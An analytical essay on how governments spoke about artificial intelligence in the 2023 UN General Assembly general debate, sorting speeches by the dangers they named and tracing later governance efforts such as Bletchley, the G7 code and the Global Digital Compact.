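Olaf Scholz, the German chancellor, connected the social harms with the concerns of poorer countries. Digital Watch Observatory quotes him as saying that AI could create new divides "if only a few benefit from it" or if access was limited to richer countries. He said it could also do so if algorithms took account of only part of reality, which CADE's *AI and global divide* presents as a limit on what the algorithms can comprehend.

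The two problems need different solutions. A faster internet connection gives a village access to a chatbot, but chatbots are trained mostly on text in English and a few other widely used languages. A Zambian who asks a medical question in Bemba, which has several million speakers but not much text online, is likely to get a worse answer than someone asking in English. In 2023 the answer could also cost more, because OpenAI charged software developers by the fragment of text, and its models split text in many African and Asian languages into several times as many fragments as the same text in English.

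Stanley Kakubo, Zambia's foreign minister, was the most hopeful about what AI might do for a poor country. "Imagine using A.I. to deliver lifesaving medicines to that seemingly forgotten grandmother", he said in the prepared text his government submitted. He also imagined using precision irrigation to make better use of Zambia's fertile soil. These hopes were more modest than the end to scarcity that Netanyahu had asked his listeners to imagine.

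Kakubo spoke at length about finance before he mentioned AI. He called for cheaper loans to heavily indebted countries and listed AI, renewable energy, food and health care among the sectors that a reformed financial system should help to develop, according to the United Nations' *With Planet ‘Under Siege’, Member States Must Safeguard Earth’s Natural Resources*. It makes sense that he began with finance, because Zambia had defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020 and had only just agreed terms with its main government creditors, and about half its people had no electricity. Drones can deliver medicine where roads are bad, but only if somebody pays for the medicine, the drones and the electricity to charge them.

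Kakubo spoke of AI as an opportunity, but Digital Watch Observatory reports that Zambia also wanted countries to use digital technology responsibly and ethically, and to form new alliances to develop rules for it. He did not mention loss of control, extinction or any similar danger in connection with AI.

Retno Marsudi, the foreign minister of Indonesia, said on Saturday that access to "safe and secure digital technology for developing countries, including AI", was crucial for growth. She did not say what would make such technology safe. On the same day Demeke Mekonnen Hassen, the deputy prime minister of Ethiopia, said countries should use AI responsibly and for the benefit of humanity. This was his only sentence on AI. It would have fit equally well in Dowden's or Abela's speech, and it did not address whether AI's benefits would be shared fairly.

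India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the New Delhi meeting of the G20, the group of major economies that India had chaired that year, had given priority to using AI responsibly. He also complained of structural inequities, the misuse of market power and "vaccine apartheid", his term for the way rich countries bought up the first Covid-19 vaccines. He did not apply these complaints to AI, but other governments might, because a country that waited a year for vaccines has good reason to doubt that rich countries will share the next important technology promptly.

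According to a summary by Digital Watch Observatory, Morocco was among the countries that wanted to share the benefits of technology equally, and it called for solidarity in scientific research on AI. The summary lists Turkmenistan, Zambia and Andorra among the countries that thought AI could improve living conditions.

Denis Moncada, Nicaragua's foreign minister, made the angriest claim to a share in AI. He objected to the name, saying that technologies "pretentiously called 'artificial intelligence'" were the product of human intelligence. He demanded full participation for the peoples whose "blood and resources", he said, had made "these advances of the conquerors" possible. He argued that poorer countries were owed this. He spoke of danger as well as development, saying that in malevolent hands these technologies were "weapons of mass destruction".

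Yván Gil, Venezuela's foreign minister, likewise had two concerns. He wanted UN regulation to stop a few from controlling the new tools for their own interests, and he rejected their use "to destabilize legitimate governments and destroy social harmony". Pirc Musar might have agreed with much of this in principle. But a government decides for itself which governments are legitimate and what destroys social harmony, and Venezuela's had a record of jailing its opponents.

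Sharing AI fairly between countries doesn't guarantee that it will be shared fairly within them. Turkmenistan censored the internet more heavily than almost any other state. In the speech where he described the Spanish girls, Boric also accused Nicaragua's rulers of persecuting anyone who disagreed with them. If such governments get better AI, it may improve their citizens' clinics, but it will also improve police surveillance. Moncada and Gil spoke as though peoples and their governments wanted the same things.

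### The Havana summit and the UN's headline

Many of these countries had discussed technology in Havana on 15 and 16 September, days before the general debate began, at a meeting of the Group of 77 and China. The Group of 77 is an alliance of developing countries that by then had 134 members. Cuba, which held the chair, chose science, technology and innovation as the subject. In their declaration, the members rejected technological monopolies and other practices that they said held back poorer countries. Mottley was probably referring to this meeting when she told the Assembly, "We left Cuba last week".

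The summit helps to explain why several speeches about access sound alike. Indonesia, Zambia, Morocco, Turkmenistan, Ethiopia, India, Nicaragua and Venezuela all belonged to the group. Membership did not determine what a government said, however. Singapore also belonged, and its foreign minister warned of unintended wars.

On Friday 22 September, when both Netanyahu and Dowden spoke, the UN's press summary of the day had a headline about action and regulation "to Ensure Technology Facilitates Development, Not Inequality". Its opening section is mostly about access. Ntsokoane Samuel Matekane, the prime minister of Lesotho, said that rural communities still lacked full digital access, and Kausea Natano of Tuvalu hoped that digital services would bring his citizens education and health care that had been out of reach. The section introduces Dowden "on a positive note", with his claims that AI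 could help solve every problem under discussion and could be open to everyone, but omits his warning of extinction.

The headline reasonably summarized what many speakers said that day, but it poorly reflected the two longest passages on AI, in which the speakers expressed fears beyond inequality. The UN's writers may have looked for a theme that would cover leaders from Malta to Bangladesh, and development was also the theme of the week.

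### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

The case for putting access and present harms first begins with how many people were offline. Singapore's foreign minister told the Assembly that more than 2 billion people lacked internet access, and the UN's telecommunications agency put the figure at 2.6 billion that year. People who are offline can't use a chatbot to learn English or diagnose a sick goat, but AI can still affect them. A family without internet access may depend on a cousin's wages from a call centre, and AI could eliminate that job.

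Countries also need more than an internet connection to benefit from AI. The United Nations University, writing about the UN's expert group on AI, asked whether a few companies would build the powerful applications while everyone else supplied the data and paid for the results. It also raised the possibility that AI would help countries that had missed the earlier industrial revolutions catch up. The outcome depends partly on prices and on who owns the models, and poor countries have little influence over either.

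Developing countries may also have little influence over the rules. Suppose the leading countries decide that powerful AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and require a licence to train a large model. The companies that already have large models can afford the lawyers and the tests. A laboratory in Nairobi probably can't, even if its work is harmless. Many developing countries remember a precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their bombs for the time being, while its other members promise not to build any. India never joined and has always called the treaty discriminatory. A safety agreement on AI could preserve the existing ranking of countries in the same way, even though those at the top would sincerely mean to protect everyone.

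Leaders' attention is also limited, so an hour that a president spends on the risk of extinction from AI is an hour not spent on hunger. Mottley told the Assembly that 735 million people had suffered chronic hunger the year before and that more than 60 countries faced trouble with their debts. Kakubo said that over 150 million people in Africa were going hungry, according to the Lusaka Times (2023). Nobody disputes that these people exist, while experts disagree about whether AI could ever cause extinction. On this view, only countries whose citizens have enough to eat are in a position to focus on extinction.

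But fear of AI does not appear to have crowded out hunger or debt at the 2023 debate. Digital Watch Observatory (2023) calculated that digital subjects of every kind, from cybercrime to school computers, made up about 2.5% of the words in the speeches. Warnings of extinction or loss of control must have made up far less. Mottley, by contrast, said that AI was "not in the immediate focal point of many" because the climate crisis was taking up all the attention, and she plainly thought that AI deserved more.

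The objection is more convincing when it concerns how attention to AI is divided. A government with ten officials working on AI has to decide what they should do, and Dowden said that Britain's summit would focus on frontier technology and "the most serious possible risks", which would have excluded fake nude pictures of schoolgirls. But one concern need not displace the other. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, false information or jobs. These results weaken the objection but don't refute it, because the experiments measured how ordinary readers felt, not how ministries spend their budgets.

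Another reply is that a loss of control severe enough to threaten humanity would endanger every country, including those without data centres. Zambians would run the same risk as Californians, but they would receive far less of the profit and have no say in how companies in San Francisco tested their models. Mottley made this kind of argument about the climate. She said that oil and gas companies had long known the consequences of their actions, and she spoke for small states that "may not exist in the future" because of emissions that were mostly not their own. If AI carries an existential risk, the countries that don't build it have at least as strong a complaint as low-lying islands do, and fairness is a reason for them to take the risk seriously.

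But the reply doesn't show that the risk is large, and a poor country may reasonably weigh it differently from a rich one. Nearly 5 million children under five died in 2022, most in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. If AI would soon make medicine much cheaper, delaying it several years for safety could lead to many deaths there and few in Britain. This argument against delay holds only if the benefits would reach those children, and Scholz and Kakubo worried that they might not.

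Zambia's foreign minister also sensibly spent his time on irrigation, since he could do much more about it than about the training of frontier models. But a country can support safety rules without giving up its claim to a share, and what it loses depends on the rules. If OpenAI has to test a new model before releasing it, Zambians may wait a few months longer for it and lose little else. If the rules restrict who may buy advanced chips, Zambia could be unable to build a data centre even once it had the money and the electricity to run one.

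## How many leaders spoke of each danger

Most governments did not mention AI in the 2023 general debate. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023) counted 39 speeches that did, which is the figure usually cited. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, runs the observatory. The report also counted 94 speakers who raised any digital subject. Digital development came up in 44 speeches and cybersecurity in 23.

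The UN's communications department used an AI tool to analyze 178 speeches and found that the top concerns were climate, development and peace, according to UN News' *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns*. In the regional breakdown, AI was a prominent topic only among "Western Europe and other" states, the UN group that includes Israel, Canada and Australia.

### Why the counts differ

A count of words can give a very different picture from a count of speakers, because one long passage on AI can outweigh a dozen short ones. The UN team presented its results as a cloud of the most-used words, which the World Economic Forum's *These are world leaders' top 3 concerns* reproduces. If the average speech had 1,800 words, the most that the UN's suggested limits allow, the whole debate came to about 350,000 words. At the observatory's figure of 2.51%, fewer than 9,000 of those words would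 be on digital subjects, and Dowden alone would account for about a fifth of them.

The count also depends on the search terms. A search for "existential" finds Penny Wong of Australia, who used the word about war between great powers, and Armenia's foreign minister, who used it about Azerbaijan's attacks on Armenians, as Reaching Critical Will recorded. A search for "artificial intelligence" could miss a speaker who describes a drone that picks its own target. For translated speeches, the translator's choice of words also affects the count.

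Digital Watch Observatory used an AI tool to draft its summaries, which its experts then refined, but some mistakes remained. One daily report describes Luis Abinader, the president of the Dominican Republic, as the president of Dominica. The total of 39 is also hard to reproduce. The observatory's published list of AI remarks names 38 member states plus the Holy See, the European Union and Guterres, which makes 41, and its daily reports add Austria, Serbia, Slovakia and Uruguay.

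Counts also differ in whom they include. The 94 speakers on digital subjects include Guterres, although he spoke before the debate opened. The UN described its 178 speakers as leaders and ministers, so its count may leave out ambassadors, who spoke for Canada and Morocco. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts about 39 speeches in 2023 with two mentions in 2017, but the 2017 figure apparently leaves out Guterres's own mention.

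Even so, the number of delegations raising AI clearly rose. Khalilur Rahman, who presided over the Assembly in 2026, said that 128 delegations raised AI that year, up from only five four years earlier, in the last debate before ChatGPT. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that more delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the 128 were out of 194 statements. Neither source explains how the UN counted, but a change in method alone is unlikely to have produced an increase from five to 128.

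### A rule for sorting the speeches

A total doesn't show what the speakers were afraid of. The table below covers every member state that the observatory connects with AI, plus China and Sri Lanka, which it missed. A speech qualifies if the speaker named AI or described machines that fight without a human decision. It goes into the first of these categories that it fits:

- Takeover: the speaker warned of human extinction, or of people losing control to machines.
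- Control language: the speaker called AI "existential", or said that technology must not rule people, without saying what would happen.
- War: the speaker named war or weapons.
- Society: the speaker named jobs, democracy or rights, including privacy and disinformation.
- Development: the speaker named only benefits, research or access.
- General: the speaker named only rules, or a risk without specifying it.

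The last category is necessary because a quarter of the speakers said only that AI was a challenge or that countries should use it responsibly. To be counted, a speaker must also have presented the danger as real and mentioned it aloud, so passages that appear only in a prepared text do not count.

An asterisk marks a head of government, including presidents who are both head of state and head of government. Quotation marks enclose the speaker's words, often in translation, and the rest is paraphrase.

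| Country | Speaker | Office | Category | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Oliver Dowden | Deputy prime minister | Takeover | "risk of extinction" |
| Israel | Benjamin Netanyahu | Prime minister* | Takeover | machines "could eventually control humans" |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Prime minister* | Control language | technology serves humanity "and not vice versa" |
| Monaco | Albert II | Prince | Control language | "existential threats" |
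| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | Ralph Gonsalves | Prime minister* | Control language | "seemingly uncontrollable chariots" |
| United States | Joe Biden | President* | Control language | "not the other way around" |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Gaston Browne | Prime minister* | War | autonomous weapons in criminal hands |
| Costa Rica | Arnoldo André Tinoco | Foreign minister | War | resolution on autonomous weapons |
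| Germany | Olaf Scholz | Chancellor* | War | generative AI as a weapon |
| New Zealand | Nanaia Mahuta | Foreign minister | War | limits on autonomous weapons |
| Nicaragua | Denis Moncada | Foreign minister | War | "weapons of mass destruction" |
| Philippines | Enrique Manalo | Foreign minister | War | rules on autonomous weapons |
| Singapore | Vivian Balakrishnan | Foreign minister | War | "unintended conflicts" |
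| Sri Lanka | Ranil Wickremesinghe | President* | War | nuclear conflict "triggered by autonomous control" |
| Ukraine | Volodymyr Zelenskyy | President | War | "trained to combat well" |
| Argentina | Alberto Fernández | President* | Society | preservation of work |
| Barbados | Mia Mottley | Prime minister* | Society | "Our democracy cannot survive" |
| Bulgaria | Rumen Radev | President | Society | human rights and democracy |
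| Chile | Gabriel Boric | President* | Society | fake nude pictures of girls |
| Iceland | Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir | Foreign minister | Society | bots that spread "hate, lies and fear" |
| Slovakia | Zuzana Čaputová | President | Society | "our democratic way of life" |
| Slovenia | Nataša Pirc Musar | President | Society | human rights and disinformation |
| Sweden | Tobias Billström | Foreign minister | Society | "human rights" |
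| Venezuela | Yván Gil | Foreign minister | Society | "destabilize legitimate governments" |
| Andorra | Xavier Espot Zamora | Head of government* | Development | better living conditions |
| Indonesia | Retno Marsudi | Foreign minister | Development | access for developing countries |
| Malta | Robert Abela | Prime minister* | Development | AI as a "global good" |
| Morocco | Omar Hilale | Ambassador | Development | solidarity in research |
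| Serbia | Aleksandar Vučić | President | Development | national AI institute |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol | President* | Development | fair access |
| Turkmenistan | Serdar Berdimuhamedov | President* | Development | prosperity for humanity |
| Uruguay | Luis Lacalle Pou | President* | Development | tool for integration and development |
| Zambia | Stanley Kakubo | Foreign minister | Development | medicines and irrigation |
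| Austria | Alexander Schallenberg | Foreign minister | General | disruptive technology |
| Cameroon | Lejeune Mbella Mbella | Foreign minister | General | a challenge to confront |
| Canada | Bob Rae | Ambassador | General | "concerned about artificial intelligence" |
| China | Han Zheng | Vice-president | General | "AI governance framework" |
| Ethiopia | Demeke Mekonnen Hassen | Deputy prime minister | General | responsible use |
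| India | Subrahmanyam Jaishankar | Foreign minister | General | responsible use |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida | Prime minister* | General | trustworthy AI |
| Nepal | Pushpa Kamal Dahal | Prime minister* | General | "potential misuse" |
| North Macedonia | Stevo Pendarovski | President | General | significant changes in our lives |
| Somalia | Hamza Abdi Barre | Prime minister* | General | "new and terrifying threats" |
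| Spain | Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister* | General | "barely concealed risks" |

In total, 44 member states mentioned AI. The other 149 either did not speak or, as far as these records show, did not mention it, though a few may have done so in a sentence that nobody listed. Among the non-members, the Holy See would go under War, as would the European Union for a remark about military rivalry. Guterres would go under Control language for the phrase "more danger than we can control".

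### The hard cases

Biden and Meloni belong in the same category because both wanted people to rule technology and neither described machines taking over. There is a good case for moving Meloni to Society, since her stated fears were about jobs and concentrated power. But Biden also mentioned oppression, so moving only her would require guessing what each of them meant.

Albert II is in the same category only because he used the word "existential"; otherwise he would be under War. Gonsalves is under War because he mentioned "chariots". The bracketed passage he skipped would not have changed his category, since it did not say that AI could kill everyone or take control.

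The observatory listed Abela under existential threats, but he was trying to calm the fear of losing control of AI, so his words do not count as a warning. This is the clearest case of sorting by keyword giving the wrong answer.

Wickremesinghe's "autonomous control" comes close to Takeover, but he was talking about a machine that starts a nuclear war, not one that rules the survivors or that nobody can switch off. Moncada is counted under War because he called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the wrong hands, although he spent most of the passage demanding a share of the technology. Classifying speeches by the gravest danger they mention will always make some leaders seem more alarmed than they were.

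### China and France

China did address AI, although the observatory reported that China and France had been "curiously silent" on digital matters. Vice-president Han Zheng spoke on 21 September, and the text of his speech, *Build a Community with a Shared Future for Mankind* (Han, 2023), supports the UN as the main channel for "creating a widely accepted AI governance framework, standards and norms". China's foreign ministry posted that text the next day, and the copy on the UN's website has the same sentence. Both are official texts, not recordings, and speakers sometimes skip passages, as Gonsalves's brackets show. But a separate transcription of the week's remarks on AI also includes the sentence, so Han almost certainly said it.

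A summary could easily miss Han's sentence on AI because it comes at the end of a paragraph about nuclear weapons, a UN protocol on firearms and the clearing of landmines in South-East Asia. Its position suggests that China thought of AI partly as a security matter, but Han named no danger, so he goes under General.

None of the other lists contradicts the report about France. The observatory's records show that France raised technology in every debate from 2017 to 2021, and AI specifically in 2018 and 2020, but no digital subject in 2022. China raised no digital subject in three of those six years, so France's silence in 2023 was more surprising than China's would have been. But it is weak evidence that France did not care, since a foreign minister with 15 minutes to speak and a war in Europe to address has to leave things out.

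### Strict and loose totals

Two of the 193 member states warned of extinction or of machines beyond human control, counting only Takeover language. A looser count that includes Control language gives six, or about 3%.

| Category | Member states | Heads of government | High-income countries | Western group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control language | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| War | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
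| Society | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Development | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| General | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All who mentioned AI | 44 | 19 | 23 | 14 |

Netanyahu is the only head of government who counts on the strict reading. Biden, Meloni and Gonsalves also count on the loose one, which makes four of the 19 who mentioned AI. Counting only heads of government excludes Dowden, who made the longest argument about extinction, and Balakrishnan, who made the most careful one about war, as well as Albert II and Zelenskyy, who are heads of state only. The claim that "world leaders" warned of human extinction at the 2023 debate relies on Dowden, a deputy prime minister.

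The most senior speakers were less likely than others to raise AI. Twenty-six leaders raised it, including seven heads of state who do not run their governments. That is about a fifth of the 136 leaders whom Dennis Francis counted, according to the United Nations. The other 18 speakers who raised it were deputies, ministers and ambassadors, from nearly a third of the countries that did not send a leader. Perhaps presidents and prime ministers spent their time on wars and debts and left newer subjects to others. The gap could also be chance, since it depends on fewer than ten speeches.

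### Wealth and region

Rich countries were more likely to mention AI. The World Bank classed about 60 member states as high-income that year, and 23 of them (38%) mentioned it, compared with 21 of the other 133 (16%). Only five of Africa's 54 member states did: Cameroon, Ethiopia, Morocco, Somalia and Zambia.

It is less clear whether wealth also affected what speakers feared. Both countries under Takeover are rich, and so are all but Saint Vincent and the Grenadines among the six on the loose reading. But rich countries gave more than half of the 44 speeches. A random draw of six speeches would include five or more from high-income countries about 11% of the time, so the pattern could easily be luck.

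Region fits the pattern better. Five of the six belong to the UN's Western European and Others Group, which gave only 14 of the 44 speeches (counting the United States, which attends the group as an observer). A random draw would produce this less than 1% of the time, or about 3% if Meloni moves to Society. These odds overstate the pattern's strength, because anyone who tries enough groupings after reading the speeches will find one that fits. Still, the pattern agrees with the UN's finding that AI was prominent only in this group. A plausible reason is that the argument about extinction had mostly taken place in English, among companies and researchers in America and Britain, and Britain was about to host a summit on the subject.

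There were many exceptions. Fifteen of the 29 Western states, including France, apparently said nothing about AI, and Malta's prime minister argued against fear. Some poor countries spoke of dangers as well as access. Sri Lanka raised nuclear war, and Somalia, one of the poorest countries in the world, used the most frightening adjective. Four of the nine countries listed under Development are rich, and Germany would have been a fifth if Scholz had not also mentioned weapons. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes a tendency for richer and poorer countries to divide over how far the UN should govern AI. In the 2023 speeches, they divided much less clearly over its dangers.

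### "Surprisingly strong support"?

The compiler who called Malta "completely dismissive" concluded that the speeches showed "surprisingly strong support from the world's governments for taking AI risk seriously". That conclusion is wrong if "AI risk" means extinction and loss of control, as it often does. Two governments clearly raised those dangers, and four more may have alluded to them. Such a compilation can easily give readers a different impression, because it puts the speeches that mention AI one after another and leaves out the roughly 150 that don't.

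The case is stronger if "AI risk" covers any serious harm. The first four categories contain 24 countries, more than half of those that mentioned AI, and Somalia, Spain, Nepal and Canada also expressed worry without saying exactly what about. These 28 countries are still only about one in seven member states, but governments choose their own subjects in the general debate, and hardly any had chosen AI a year earlier, so "surprisingly" is fair. The United States, Britain and China, where companies were building most of the leading models, all brought up AI, and their views matter more to its safety than those of the many governments without an AI industry.

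The word "support" is harder to defend, because expressing concern in a speech does not commit a government to anything, and a leader's silence does not show opposition. No speaker on the list argued that AI was harmless, and even Abela wanted countries to act together. The best evidence of support is Digital Watch Observatory's list of 16 member states, including Malta and Zambia, that called for international cooperation or common rules on AI. Their reasons for wanting rules were very different, and few said who should write the rules.

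## Who should govern AI

No one in the 2023 debate argued against international cooperation on AI, and many governments asked for it. Governments disagreed about who should write the rules. Some wanted the UN or a new agency under it to write them. Others preferred to start with the few countries where companies were building the technology.

### The three models that Guterres named

On the opening morning, Guterres told the Assembly that some people had called for a new global body on AI. They included the heads of OpenAI, who had proposed in May that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency should oversee superintelligence. Guterres named that agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. He did not explain how these bodies work, and their powers differ greatly.

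The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Governments declare how much uranium and plutonium they hold, and inspectors count it, seal containers and install cameras. If the declarations and counts do not match, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. A similar agency for AI might require countries to declare their large data centres and let inspectors see what companies are training there. The inspectors could count specialised chips, but a finished model would be harder to track because it is a file that fits on a few hard drives. A thief could run it on far fewer chips than its makers needed to train it. Inspectors also can't stop a government determined to cheat. North Korea expelled the nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Governments might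 have much less time to respond to a violation involving AI.

The civil aviation organization sets standards for pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and the like. Each country's regulator licenses its airlines, and the organization audits the regulators. If a country falls short, others may refuse to let its airlines in, so even reluctant governments have a reason to comply. Under a similar system for AI, governments would agree on tests for powerful models, national regulators would apply them, and countries could keep out models from places with lax regulators. Netanyahu had also mentioned civil aviation in Fremont. But aviation standards draw on a century of crash investigations, and in 2023 there were no agreed tests for the most advanced models. Restricting access to foreign markets would also do little to control a model that a company or an army used only internally, and the aviation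 treaty itself exempts military aircraft.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has no power over anyone. Since 1988 it has recruited hundreds of scientists at a time to review the published research, and governments have approved each summary line by line. A government finds it harder to dismiss conclusions that its own delegates have approved. But the panel took about eight years to complete its sixth assessment, which it finished in March 2023. An AI panel on the same timetable would have started two years before researchers invented the type of model behind ChatGPT.

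Guterres said the proposed body could give governments "information and expertise", a role that fits the climate panel much better than the other two models. A secretary-general cannot bind governments, so he said the UN was "ready to host" discussions, "depending on the decisions of Member States", and promised to appoint the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Singapore, South Korea, Monaco and Slovenia welcomed the advisory body, according to Digital Watch Observatory.

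### A new organization, or the UN itself

Scholars had proposed many designs for a new institution, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals. In the debate, only the Holy See, South Korea and Spain clearly supported creating one, and they seem to have had different bodies in mind.

Gallagher (2023), in *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity*, supported an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence to promote the "fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful uses". His wording closely follows Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members help with nuclear energy. He did not ask for the inspections that the treaty requires in return. An organization that shared knowledge would suit Zambia or Nicaragua, but sharing the most dangerous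 capabilities would make misuse easier.

In *Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol before the 78th Session* (2023), South Korea's president repeated his earlier proposal for an organization under the UN to set rules on "digital ethics". He was most concerned about fake news, which he thought put freedom and the market economy at risk. He said South Korea would host a Global AI Forum to support the organization's creation. Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, offered to house "the future international artificial intelligence agency" but did not say what it would do (Government of Spain, *President of the Government's Address to the 78th Session General Debate*, 2023).

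Other governments wanted the UN to take charge of governing AI, though not necessarily through a new agency. Nepal's prime minister complained of a "void of international governance", according to the transcripts in *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, and Venezuela's foreign minister wanted UN regulation to stop a few from controlling AI. Singapore's foreign minister was optimistic because a UN working group on cybersecurity, which his country chaired, had made "steady progress". That group was open to every member state and had agreed reports by consensus in 2022 and 2023, despite very poor relations between Russia and the West.

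Han wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for AI rules, but "with full respect for the governance principles and practices of all countries". That condition could let a government accept UN rules and still censor chatbots or use AI to watch its citizens. China also had a practical reason to prefer the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and many friends in the General Assembly. But it does not belong to the G7, the group of seven rich democracies in which Italy and Japan wanted to work on AI.

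### Britain, the G7 and the "leading nations"

Britain planned to invite selected governments, companies and researchers to its November summit on frontier AI. Dowden said AI needed "a new form of multilateralism", because technology companies often had "country-sized influence". He wanted governments to meet more than once a year, and he hoped Britain's taskforce would become a permanent body with "an international offer". He still named the UN first among the places where Britain would work with "like-minded allies", followed by the G7 and two other groups made up mostly of rich countries. He also admitted that governments might not know which forums to use.

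The G7 had begun its own work on generative AI, the Hiroshima AI Process, in May 2023. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's text of his speech, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida described the process to the Assembly as a step towards trustworthy AI and asked for international rules "compatible with human dignity". Meloni called for "global governance mechanisms", but she planned to pursue them through the G7, which Italy would chair in 2024. Decode39 reported that she wanted to apply what she called "algorethics", or ethics for algorithms. The G7's seven countries can't govern the world's AI alone, but they can draft rules and invite others to adopt them.

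Biden kept every option open. He promised to work through the UN, through other international bodies and directly with other leaders.

Netanyahu called on the "leading nations" but did not name a forum. His remarks in Fremont suggest that he would have begun with a group of like-minded states, as Dowden might have. Israel does not belong to the G7, and the General Assembly regularly passes resolutions against it by large majorities, so a new group of countries that were good at AI would probably have given it more influence than either.

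### Speed and expertise against legitimacy

One argument for having a small group govern AI is that few people knew enough to write the rules. In 2023 only a handful of companies could train a frontier model, and nearly all of them were in the United States, Britain or China. A test agreed on by those three governments would have covered most of the world's frontier AI even if the other 190 UN members had ignored it. Few of those 190 governments employed anyone who could run such a test. A small group can also usually agree faster, which matters a great deal if, as Dowden believed, AI changes as much in days or hours as other technologies do in years.

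Banking offers a precedent. In 1988 regulators from about a dozen rich countries, meeting in Basel, agreed on how much capital banks should hold against losses. More than 100 countries eventually adopted their rules without a treaty. But the rules treated a loan to a rich country's government as risk-free and a loan to most other governments as fully risky, which tended to make borrowing more expensive for countries that had no say, such as Zambia. The regulators may have meant no harm, but people who write rules know their own circumstances best.

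Gallagher warned that international forums must not become "clubs reserved for a few elites". He was speaking of diplomacy in general, but the warning also applies to AI, for practical as well as moral reasons. If only a few countries restrict dangerous training, a company can build its data centre elsewhere, much as shipowners register their vessels in countries with lax rules. The number of countries that matter also grows, because chips and methods improve every year. A model that only five companies can afford to train may be within reach of hundreds a few years later. The countries that wrote the rules would then need help from governments they had left out, which would have little reason to enforce rules they had not helped to write.

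The UN has its own weaknesses. Its 193 members usually reach consensus by leaving out whatever any of them strongly dislikes. Repressive governments would also help write any rules on surveillance or disinformation.

Leaving China out of a small group creates a harder problem than unfairness, because the group cannot then end the race to develop AI. Dowden thought that this race made AI difficult to control, and China was the West's main rival in it. Like-minded democracies can agree quickly because China is absent, and they would lose much of that speed by inviting it. A vote in the General Assembly cannot make Washington or Beijing do anything either. Both approaches therefore depend on an agreement between those two governments about the gravest dangers. The UN or a small group can prepare for that agreement by developing tests and establishing the facts, and can extend it to other countries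 afterwards.

### Bletchley and the G7 code

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than six weeks after Dowden's speech. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Israel, the United States and China were among them, so Netanyahu's "leading nations" had agreed on at least one text. The signatories warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and they mentioned the problems of controlling such models and aligning them with human intent. They did not mention extinction or accept any binding limits.

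Sixteen of the 28 signatories had raised AI in the general debate. Barbados, Malta and Zambia had also raised it but did not sign. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories, and none of them was among the five African states that spoke about AI in New York. Guterres argued at the summit that oversight should be global and based on the principles of the UN Charter, according to UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023).

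At the summit, several governments and leading companies also agreed that states should help test new models, though China did not join them. The host government asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. He published an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025, well before the UN had a scientific panel. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. South Korea, which had asked for a UN organization, co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain and held its Global AI Forum alongside it.

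The G7 moved even faster. On 30 October 2023 it published voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In May 2024 Kishida announced in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event* that 49 countries and regions had joined a group of "friends" of the G7 process. Many were already members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Meloni kept her promise to put AI on the agenda in 2024 and invited Pope Francis to speak about it at the G7 summit in June.

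### From the advisory body to the Global Dialogue

Guterres appointed his advisory body in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and elsewhere. He had promised recommendations by the end of the year, but those were only preliminary. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. This is probably the best evidence for Gallagher's complaint about clubs.

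The advisory body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange on technical standards, and a fund to help poorer countries. It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being, so there was none for Spain to host. It said states might need an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious.

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the July resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capabilities. Each country supported the other's text. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that governments acknowledged in the American-led resolution that "improper or malicious" design or use of AI could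 create risks. Neither resolution was binding or created an institution. The two rivals could agree on general aims, which is much easier than agreeing on limits for either of them.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that Guterres had said a year earlier was "urgently" needed. Sweden had led the negotiations, first with Rwanda and then with Zambia. According to Just Security, states committed to setting up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Neither the compact nor the larger agreement it belongs to is binding.

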